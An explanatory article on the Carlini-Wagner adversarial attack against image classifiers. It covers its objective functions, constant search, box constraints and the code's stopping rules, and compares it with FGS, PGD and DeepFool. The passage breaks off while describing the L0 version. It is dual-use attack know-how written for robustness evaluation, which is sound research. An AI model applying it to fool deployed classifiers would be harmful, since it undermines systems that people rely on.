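# The Carlini-Wagner attack on image classifiers and the rules by which it stops

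## Adversarial images and two ways of searching for them

The Carlini-Wagner attack alters an image so that a neural network labels it wrongly but a person hardly notices the change. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to test a defence that had held up well against earlier attacks. It has three versions, each using a different measure of how far an image has changed. Two of them end each inner search at the first image that fools the network, while the main version continues and tries to make the change smaller. The reason to continue depends on the purpose of the search, which differs among attacks on image classifiers.

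### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ pixel intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A grey-scale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 784 of them. The layers of the network turn $x$ into one score per class, $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_m$. These scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

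$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People read $F(x)_i$ as the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest probability. The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It never changes the order of the classes, so an attacker who wants a different label can work on the logits alone.

An adversarial image is an image $x' = x + \delta$ that lies close to a correctly classified image $x$ but gets a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported such images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they altered photographs almost invisibly, and AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled every one of them an ostrich. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On a small MNIST network,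 changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

The attacker needs to know the network to find the right direction. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) defines a threat model as a specification of the attacker's knowledge, goals and methods. Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and every weight. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and hope that the images also fool the original. White-box access matters in practice because it gives the attacker gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per pixel, each giving how fast the loss $J$ would rise if that pixel got brighter.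 The loss is the measure of error used in training, and it is high when the network gives class $y$ a low probability. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list.

A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong class $t$ and succeeds when $C(x') = t$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than the correct one. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks because they regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

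### Measuring the change

The attacks here use three definitions of "close". The $L_0$ norm of a change $\delta$ counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Changing a three-pixel image from $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9)$ to $(0.2, 0.8, 0.5)$ gives $\delta = (0, 0.3, -0.4)$. Two pixels differ, so $L_0 = 2$. The straight-line distance is $L_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the largest change to any pixel is $L_\infty = 0.4$. A different change to the same image, $\delta = (0.25, 0.25, -0.25)$, has $L_0 = 3$, $L_2 \approx 0.43$ and $L_\infty = 0.25$. The second change is smaller in $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ but larger in $L_0$, so "the smallest change that fools the network" has a definite meaning only for a given norm.

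The gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.25 and an $L_2$ distortion of $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 in both norms. None of the three norms faithfully measures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

### Searching for the smallest change

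Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a minimisation:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition, a box constraint, keeps every pixel within the legal range. An attack that tries to solve this problem is called a minimum-distortion attack. The condition on the label makes the problem difficult because the label jumps from one class to another, leaving no slope for gradient descent to follow. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, gives this as the reason gradient descent cannot solve the problem directly.

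Szegedy and colleagues got round this by moving the label into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|\delta\| + J(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term penalises distance and the second penalises failure to look like class $t$. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and the attack is named after it. The constant $c$ sets the weight on distance. When $c$ is small, the solution is far from $x$ and deep inside the target class, while a large $c$ keeps it near $x$ but may prevent it from ever reaching the class. The closest adversarial image lies near the largest $c$ that still works, and the attacker finds it by solving the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the *smallest* $c$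 that works, which seems to be a mistake because $c$ multiplies the distance term in their formula. Carlini and Wagner describe searching for the $c$ that yields the closest adversarial image.) The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises a weighted sum, with an outer search over $c$, but replaces $J$ with a different classification term.

The L-BFGS attack chooses which $c$ to keep by checking whether the finished solution for each $c$ succeeds. Nothing in the formulation stops the optimiser early when the label changes. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minimum higher than the global one. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

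Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took a more geometric route to the smallest $L_2$ change. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is linear: it computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and reads the label off the sign. The boundary between the classes is then a flat surface, and the shortest way across is straight at it:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Near any image, a linear function approximates the neural network. DeepFool computes that approximation, takes the step that would just reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new position. When there are many classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest one, so the attack is untargeted.

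DeepFool stops searching as soon as the label changes. Because its steps tend to land on the boundary, it then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. It does not try to shrink the change afterwards. Its distortions are small because each step is only as long as the linear approximation requires, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough. They also say that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest possible change.

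Earlier attacks also stopped on success, ending the search at the first image that fooled the classifier. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Carlini and Wagner also describe, changes the most influential pixels a few at a time until the classifier assigns the target label or the number of changed pixels passes a limit.

### Searching within a budget

The other way to pose the problem is to fix the permitted distortion $\epsilon$ in advance and look for the most damaging change inside it:

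$$\text{maximise } J(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This is a fixed-budget attack. The distance has become the constraint, and a change that uses up the whole budget is no worse than one that uses half.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGS):

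$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 where the entry is 0), so almost every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear, a change $\delta$ would raise it by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. Each $\delta_i$ can be anything from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves to its limit with the same sign as $g_i$, whatever the size of $g_i$. A pixel with a weak gradient contributes little, but the $L_\infty$ norm limits each pixel separately, so moving it doesn't restrict the others. For a targeted attack, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the same formula with a minus sign and the target class $t$ in place of $y$.

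For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGS finds the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGS with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deeper networks the method is only an approximation, but at the same $\epsilon$ a multi-layer network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. FGS stops after one step without checking whether the label has changed.

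A gradient is only a good guide near the point where it was computed, and one long step can overshoot the region where it holds. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the step up, in what they named the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big) \Big\}$$

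Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is much smaller than $\epsilon$. The method computes a new gradient at each $x_k$. Clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original $x$ and within the legal range of intensities.

Kurakin and colleagues worked with intensities from 0 to 255 and set $\alpha = 1$. They fixed the number of steps beforehand at $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\epsilon)$, which comes to 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$, 20 for $\epsilon = 16$ and 36 for $\epsilon = 32$. This is slightly more than the $\epsilon$ steps a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget if it moves by 1 each time. They call the choice heuristic, meant to allow enough steps to reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable. The attack runs for the full count whatever label the network assigns. With $\epsilon = 8$, an image that fools the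 network after three steps still goes through the other seven, which push the loss higher without regard for distance. An image that doesn't fool the network at the end counts as a failure, and Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. Some variants of BIM do stop on success.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the form in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the idea, looks almost the same:

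$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big( x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big) \Big)$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ replaces any image outside the permitted region around $x$ with the nearest image inside it. If $S$ is an $L_\infty$ budget, projecting and clipping are the same operation. The remaining difference is the starting point, which Mądry and colleagues chose at random within the budget. They sometimes reran the attack from several such points.

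Their standard runs also have preset lengths: 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and either 7 or 20 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale. The mathematics does not dictate the number of steps. To find out how high the loss could climb around a few images, the same researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points for each image and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. This rule, a plateau stop, depends on the loss and not on whether the network is fooled.

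### A distance for each image, or a success rate

A minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for every image on which it succeeds. Suppose the $L_2$ distances for five test images are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 3.0. Two of the five fall within a budget of 1 and four within a budget of 2, so a single run gives the success rate at both budgets. A fixed-budget attack run at 1 would give a success rate of 40% but would not show how much more distortion the other three images needed. Learning more requires running it again at other budgets, as Kurakin and colleagues did on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with values of $\epsilon$ from 2 to 128.

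When either kind of result is wrong, it overstates the classifier's robustness. A distance comes from an image that fools the network, so the true minimum can be smaller but not larger, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats every such distance as an upper bound. When a fixed-budget attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. Mądry and colleagues, for example, attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with the same budget each time and measured 56.1% accuracy against FGS, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

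Comparisons between the two families depend on the budget chosen for the fixed-budget attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGS the smallest single $\epsilon$ that fooled a network on 90% of images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average $L_2$ change, as a fraction of the image's length, was 0.12 for FGS, 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for L-BFGS. Part of that fivefold gap arose because every image received the $\epsilon$ that the hard ones needed, and because the change was measured in $L_2$ although FGS is built for $L_\infty$. When the change was measured in $L_\infty$, with DeepFool adapted to that norm, the gap on the same network was threefold (0.024 for FGS and 0.008 for DeepFool). On this network, FGS was also about six times faster than DeepFool, which took about one second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

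Using a minimum-distortion attack at a fixed budget is easier than using a fixed-budget attack to find the minimum distortion. *σ-zero* (2024) scored its minimum-distortion attack at a fixed budget by discarding every adversarial image whose distortion exceeded the limit. It also used the limit to stop the attack early, which saved queries to the network. Stopping early did not affect the score, because reducing the distortion of an image already within the limit makes no difference to it.

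## How the attack turns misclassification into an optimisation problem

Carlini and Wagner start from the minimisation problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, measuring the distance $D$ in whichever norm the attacker chooses. They replace the condition on the label with $f(x+\delta) \le 0$, where $f$ is a function chosen so that this inequality holds exactly when the network assigns the target class $t$. Because $f$ changes gradually with the pixels, an image can improve from $f = 3$ to $f = 2$ and then to $f = 1$ before its label changes.

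They then move $f$ into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The positive trade-off constant $c$ multiplies the classification term, so a larger $c$ puts more weight on fooling the network relative to staying near the original image. In the L-BFGS attack, the constant has the opposite effect because it multiplies the distance.

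Carlini and Wagner call the original problem and this one equivalent, in the sense that some value of $c$ gives both the same solution. Vakanski (2024), in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*, describes the second problem as only an approximation to the first. Both descriptions are partly right. Suppose $f$ is zero for every image that the network puts in class $t$ and positive for all others. Let $x^*$ be the image with the lowest total for some $c$, and suppose $x^*$ succeeds. Then $x^*$ and every other successful image have $f = 0$, so their totals equal their distances. Since $x^*$ has the lowest total, it is the closest adversarial image, whatever the shape of the network's boundaries.

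This argument holds only for the lowest total anywhere, which gradient descent on a neural network may miss, so in practice the attack only approximates the closest image in class $t$. The argument also requires $f$ to be constant throughout the class. If $f$ kept falling inside the class, an image deep inside could have a lower total than the closest one. Some of the functions that Carlini and Wagner tried do keep falling.

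### The logit margin and its floor

For the $L_2$ attack, Carlini and Wagner settled on this function:

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin with its sign reversed. If the target class has a logit of 2 and the strongest other class has a logit of 5, the margin is $-3$ and $f = 3$. Any change to the pixels that raises the target's logit or lowers the other reduces $f$. When the two logits are equal, $f$ reaches zero and the label is about to change. Because the formula uses logits, Carlini and Wagner's published code, *nn robust attacks*, requires a version of the network without its softmax.

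The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, any lead is enough, and $f$ stays at zero however large the lead grows. With $\kappa = 5$, $f$ keeps falling until the lead reaches 5, where the softmax gives the target $e^5 \approx 148$ times the probability of the next most likely class. According to a comment in *l2 attack*, an adapted copy of the published code, higher values produce images that are farther from the original but more strongly misclassified. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ in their main tests and raised it when they wanted adversarial images to transfer to other networks.

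The $L_2$ attack uses the squared distance, so its full objective, written in terms of the altered image, is $\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$2(x' - x) \;+\; c\,\nabla f(x'), \qquad \nabla f(x') = \begin{cases} \nabla Z(x')_j - \nabla Z(x')_t & \text{if the margin is below } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{if the margin is above } \kappa \end{cases}$$

where $j$ is the strongest class other than $t$. At the original image the first part is zero, so the classification term alone decides which way the search sets off. The first part then grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. Once the margin passes $\kappa$, the floor makes $f$ constant and the classification gradient vanishes. The spring is still there, and it now acts alone, drawing the image straight back towards the original.

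The attack can shrink a change that already fools the network by moving the image back toward the original. When the margin falls below $\kappa$, the classification gradient returns and the next steps push the image out again, so the image hovers around the surface where the margin equals $\kappa$. The pull toward the original and the push away from it need not be exactly opposite there, and any sideways remainder moves the image along the surface to a point nearer the original. The stopping rule of each version matters because this happens only if the program continues after its first success.

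### What the constant c does

A case with one pixel shows the effect of $c$. Suppose a change of $\delta$ alters the margin from $-2$ to $-2 + 4\delta$, and $\kappa = 0$. The label then changes at $\delta = 0.5$, and the objective is

$$\delta^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4\delta,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary at $\delta = 0.5$, the objective's slope is $2\delta - 4c$. With $c = 0.1$ the two terms balance at $\delta = 0.2$, so the search settles on an image that doesn't fool the network. With $c = 0.25$ they balance at the boundary. With $c = 10$ the lowest point is still at the boundary, but the slope is about $-39$ just before it and $+1$ just after. A search with a fixed step size would overshoot the boundary and then return slowly.

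In this simple case, a $c$ that is too small makes the attack fail, while one that is too large only makes the minimum harder to reach. In real networks, a large $c$ can also increase the distortion, because the early steps follow the direction that lowers $f$ fastest, almost regardless of distance, and may reach a part of the boundary far from the closest one. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest $c$ that still produces an adversarial image. When they varied $c$ from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but with larger distortions.

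The right value of $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it. It runs the whole minimisation with one $c$, then lowers $c$ if the run succeeded or raises it if the run failed. It keeps halving the interval between values that are too small and values that work. The paper's comparison of objectives used 20 rounds of this search for each image and target class.

### Keeping pixels within range

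The box constraint remains, and plain gradient descent takes no account of it. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of imposing it.

Projected descent takes an ordinary step and then clips any pixel that has left the range. PGD does the same, but here the range is that of legal pixel values, with no budget around the original image. Clipping can disturb optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image without updating that information. Clipped descent, the second method, lets the search variable leave the range and clips only the network's input. If a pixel reaches 1.3, the network receives 1, and a small change to the pixel has no effect on $f$. The classification gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no information about whether darkening it would help.

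The third method gives up searching over pixels. It introduces a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and defines

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function whose values lie between $-1$ and 1. Whatever number the optimiser picks for $w_i$, the pixel therefore lands between 0 and 1, and the constraint disappears from the problem. With this change of variables, the $L_2$ attack takes its final form:

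$$\text{minimise over } w: \quad \Big\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big( \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) \Big)$$

The substitution reduces the flat spots of clipped descent but does not remove them entirely, because the slope of a pixel's value with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$. This slope is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, and zero at pure black or white. Pure black and white would also require an infinite $w_i$, so a program has to start a tiny distance inside the range. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

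The starting value of $w$ affects the running time. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, starts from the $w$ that reproduces the original image. According to a comment in its code, starting from $w = 0$, a uniform grey picture, takes twice as long.

### Running the search

The optimiser is Adam, which is widely used to train neural networks. For each variable, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. A variable whose gradients are consistently tiny can therefore still move at a reasonable pace, which helps with pixels near the ends of the tanh curve. Carlini and Wagner also tried gradient descent with and without momentum. Both methods found images of the same quality as Adam did but took considerably longer.

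Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, although Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. With 20 rounds of the search over $c$, the maximum is 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

Few later users run as many as 200,000 steps. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* defaults to 5 rounds of 1,000 steps, or 5,000 in all. Torchattacks runs 50 steps by default with $c$ fixed at 1, and omits the search over $c$ because, according to its documentation, the search takes too long. Someone who reports that a classifier withstood "the CW attack" may therefore have run anything from 50 to 200,000 steps. With $c$ fixed, a failure may also mean only that $c$ was too small for that image. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, credits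 the full attack with the lowest $L_2$ distortions of its time but considers it too slow to be practical for training, where a network constantly needs new adversarial images.

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner run it from several starting points, for a fixed number of steps each. They choose these points uniformly at random from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial image found so far. In an early version of their paper, they report that this reduces distortion by 12% on average.

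The last step is rounding, because the search treats brightness as continuous but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest whole number, which can undo a very small change. One of their ImageNet inputs has $299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ distortion of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them would alter each by about 0.001. Half a brightness level is about 0.002, so rounding would restore the original image exactly. Actual changes are less even, but rounding still removes some of their effect. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack tries changing single pixel values, one at a time, until it does. This repair never failed in their tests, and their reported success rates are for rounded images.

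Rounding was less of a problem for earlier attacks. FGS with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves almost every pixel by about 25 levels, so a rounding error of half a level seldom matters.

### Seven candidates for f

The logit margin performed best of the seven candidates for $f$ that Carlini and Wagner compared. They combined each candidate with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid and tested the 21 combinations on 1,000 random instances. For brevity, they print only the MNIST results.

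In the table below, $F_t$ and $Z_t$ are the probability and logit of the target class, while $F_o$ and $Z_o$ are the largest probability and logit among the other classes. The symbol $(a)^+$ means $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^a)$, is a smooth version of $(a)^+$. The loss in $f_1$ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals $-\log F_t$ for target $t$. The last column follows from the formulas.

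| | Formula as printed | Zero or less when |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_{F,t} + 1$ | $F_t$ is at most 0.37 |
| $f_2$ | $(F_o - F_t)^+$ | the target class leads |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(F_o - F_t) - \log 2$ | the target class leads |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | $F_t$ is at least 0.5 |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ | never (undefined) |
| $f_6$ | $(Z_o - Z_t)^+$ | the target class leads |
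| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(Z_o - Z_t) - \log 2$ | the target class leads |

The final $f$ of the $L_2$ attack is $f_6$ with the floor moved from 0 to $-\kappa$.

Carlini and Wagner report each result for three choices of target. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest. The average case uses a wrong class picked at random, and the worst case uses the hardest. The functions $f_6$ and $f_2$ are identical except that $f_6$ compares logits and $f_2$ compares the probabilities that the softmax computes from them. With the tanh variables, $f_6$ succeeded every time, with mean $L_2$ distortions of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 in the best, average and worst cases, while $f_2$ succeeded in only 80%, 44% and 18% of instances.

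Where an objective sometimes failed, the table averages distortion over only the successes. The distortion for $f_2$ in the worst case therefore covers only the fifth or so of instances that were easiest for it, so comparing it with the figure for $f_6$ would be misleading.

The method used to keep pixel values in the valid range mattered much less for the objectives that worked well. With $f_6$, projected gradient descent did about as well as the tanh change of variables.

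In their main evaluation on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner report mean distortions of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the $L_2$ attack, well below the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 here, and they don't explain the difference. It therefore seems safest to use the figures here only to compare the objectives with one another.

### Why probabilities suit no single c

One value of $c$ can work throughout a search only if the influence of the classification term stays roughly in proportion to that of the distance term. Using logits in the classification term makes this possible. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

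As the target's logit rises steadily, its probability follows an S-curve that is very flat at first and steep near the boundary. With two classes and a margin of $-14$, which a confident network can easily produce, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and it increases at a rate of only 0.0000008 per unit of margin. At the boundary, where the margin is zero, the rate is 0.25. The slope of $f_4$ therefore grows about 300,000-fold between these two points, while the slope of $f_6$ with respect to the margin stays at 1.

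A search with $f_4$ needs a very large $c$ to move away from the original image. Near the boundary, that same $c$ makes the classification term overwhelm the distance term, so the search advances quickly and distance has almost no effect on it. With a $c$ that suits the boundary, the search barely leaves its starting point. Carlini and Wagner's measurements fit this account. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, around the original images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial ones, and $f_4$ needed an average $c$ of about a million.

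Carlini and Wagner extend the argument to cross-entropy, $f_1$, and call it the worst of the seven objectives, but neither their table nor the calculus supports this. In the table, $f_1$ succeeded on every instance, though with larger distortions than $f_6$, while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ often failed. The logarithm in cross-entropy undoes the flattening that the softmax introduced. With two classes, the slope of $-\log F_t$ with respect to the margin is $-(1 - F_t)$, which is almost $-1$ at a margin of $-14$ and $-0.5$ at the boundary. In this two-class case, cross-entropy and $f_7$ differ only by a constant. A later study on ImageNet, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based* (2020), formally compares the losses behind the L-BFGS, iterative FGS and CW attacks, and reports that cross-entropy is faster to optimise but constrains the space that the search explores.

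Cross-entropy has a weakness beyond the boundary, where it keeps falling as the target's probability rises towards 1. Carlini and Wagner note in an early version of their paper that the search can lower the loss by moving much farther away, and so finds very strong but very distant adversarial images. The attacker then has to find the particular $c$ at which the two terms balance just inside the target class, whereas with $f_6$ a range of values can lead to the boundary.

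### Carlini's second thoughts

Five years after the paper's publication, Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, judged the attack too complicated. He recalls that Adam, the 10,000 steps, the 20 rounds of search over $c$ and the tanh variables each gave an improvement of something like 5%, but made the attack very slow and, worse in his view, hard to understand. He considers plain gradient descent without these refinements "an entirely passable attack". He prefers PGD because it is simpler, and says that he and Wagner should have done the same.

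The choice of $f$ isn't on Carlini's list, and the comparison of objectives suggests it shouldn't be. Going from $f_2$ to $f_6$ raised worst-case success from 18% to 100%, a much larger effect than 5%. Carlini still stands by the central idea that people should test networks with attacks built on gradient descent. He calls PGD better as a tool for testing defences, which doesn't imply that it finds smaller changes, since it isn't designed to minimise the change.

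He also admits that two of the printed equations are wrong "in fairly trivial ways", but doesn't say which. He later turned the list into a test question for language models, *find bug in paper*, in which the model has to identify the equations that break the specification. Anyone can check the seven formulas against that specification, which is that $f$ should be zero or less exactly when the network assigns the target class.

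The clearest error is in $f_5$. A probability is never more than 1, so $2F_t - 2$ is never positive and its logarithm is undefined. Either $-\log(2F_t)$ or $\log(2 - 2F_t)$ would be a small repair, and both are zero or less exactly when $F_t$ is at least one half. The paper still reports results for $f_5$, so the experiment presumably used a different formula from the printed one.

The other error is probably the sign of $f_1$. As printed, $f_1$ equals $1 + \log F_t$, which is lowest when the target's probability is close to zero, so minimising it would drive the image away from the class the attacker wants. Since $f_1$ always succeeded in the experiment, the program must have used the correct sign. Reversing the sign gives $-\log F_t - 1$, but this is zero or less once $F_t$ reaches about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), when another class may still be ahead with 0.6. Subtracting $\log 2$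 instead of 1 raises the threshold to one half, where no other class can be ahead.

Read strictly, $f_4$ also fails to meet the specification. If three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the first one wins, yet $f_4$ is still positive for it. But $f_4$ is only stricter than necessary, and no failed attack can satisfy it. The two mistaken equations Carlini refers to are therefore more likely to be $f_1$ and $f_5$. Carlini says that rescaling by a constant fixes both mistakes and that the final attack uses neither equation. The $L_2$ attack uses $f_6$, which meets the specification except when two classes tie exactly.

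## When each version stops, according to the paper and the code

In their paper, Carlini and Wagner specify when to stop minimising the objective only for the $L_2$ version, which takes all 10,000 Adam steps for each value of $c$. For the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions, they describe an outer loop but don't say when each search inside it ends. Those details are in the programs that Carlini offers as the paper's code in *Robust Neural Network Attacks*.

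### The $L_2$ version continues after success

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, recommends the $L_2$ attack as the first one to try on a new defence. The program has two nested loops. This summary follows a copy that another project adapted, so the default settings may not be the original ones:

```
c = 0.001
for each of 9 rounds:
    start again from the original image
    for up to 10,000 steps:
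        take one Adam step on (squared distance + c * f)
        every 1,000 steps, if early abort is on:
            end the round unless the loss has fallen by at least 0.01%
        if the image succeeds and is the closest success so far:
            keep a copy
    if any image in this round succeeded: lower c
    otherwise: raise c
return the closest success
```

Suppose an image first fools the network at step 300, at a distance of 2.1. The program saves a copy and continues to step 301. If that step produces a successful image at a distance of 2.08, the program replaces the old copy with the new one. If the step pushes the image back across the boundary, the program keeps the old copy and continues. It has to keep copies because the image at step 10,000 may not fool the network at all. An image counts as a success only if the target class leads by the confidence parameter $\kappa$.

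Carlini's comment beside the early-abort flag reads "if we stop improving, abort gradient descent early". At each check, the program compares the current loss with the loss at the previous check, a tenth of the run earlier. It ends the round unless the loss has fallen by at least 0.01%, for example from 4.0000 to 3.9996. The program doesn't use the label in this test, so a round can end this way before it has produced any successful images or after it has produced thousands.

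Most of the saving comes from rounds in which $c$ is too small, because the search settles short of the boundary and further steps would achieve nothing. But the flag can also stop a search that has stalled only temporarily and would have succeeded.

The program attacks images in batches and checks their total loss, so the flag stops all of them or none. One image that is still improving quickly can keep the whole batch running. If an image has crossed back over the boundary at the time of the check and a large $c$ multiplies its $f$, it can raise the total and end the round for the others.

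Success affects only the next value of $c$. The program multiplies $c$ by 10 after each failure until some value works, and from then on it tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 succeeds, the fifth round uses 0.55. If 0.55 fails, the sixth uses 0.775. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest working $c$ gave a distortion within 5% of what the best $c$ gave in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The program returns the closest success from all the rounds, so a bad later round can't make the result worse.

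With ten or more rounds, the last round uses the smallest $c$ that has worked for each image, which repeats an earlier search from the same starting point. If no $c$ has worked for an image, the last round uses the upper limit of 10 billion, making it a final attempt with almost no weight on distance. If early abort is on, that attempt normally ends after one step, because the program starts each round with a placeholder of one million for the previous loss, and a $c$ of 10 billion makes the real loss much larger.

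### The $L_0$ version freezes pixels until it fails

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient for gradient descent, because a tiny change to a pixel counts as much as a change from black to white. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the $L_2$ objective to identify which pixels matter and rule out the others. After each search they compute $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ for every pixel, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the pixel and $g_i$ is the gradient of $f$ there. The product estimates how much that pixel's change contributed to lowering $f$. The attack then restores the least useful pixel to its original value, keeps it fixed, and searches again with the rest. The saliency map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

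Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, implements the procedure like this:

```
allow every pixel to change; c = 0.001
repeat:
    while c is below 2,000,000:
        for up to 1,000 steps:
            take one Adam step on the L2 objective, allowed pixels only
            if the image succeeds: end the inner search
        double c
    if the inner search found nothing: return the last success
    freeze the least useful allowed pixels at their original values
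```

The inner search stops when it finds an image for which the target's logit exceeds every other logit by about 0.01. By the time the program detects this, Adam has already taken the next step, so the program undoes that step and passes the successful image to the outer loop.

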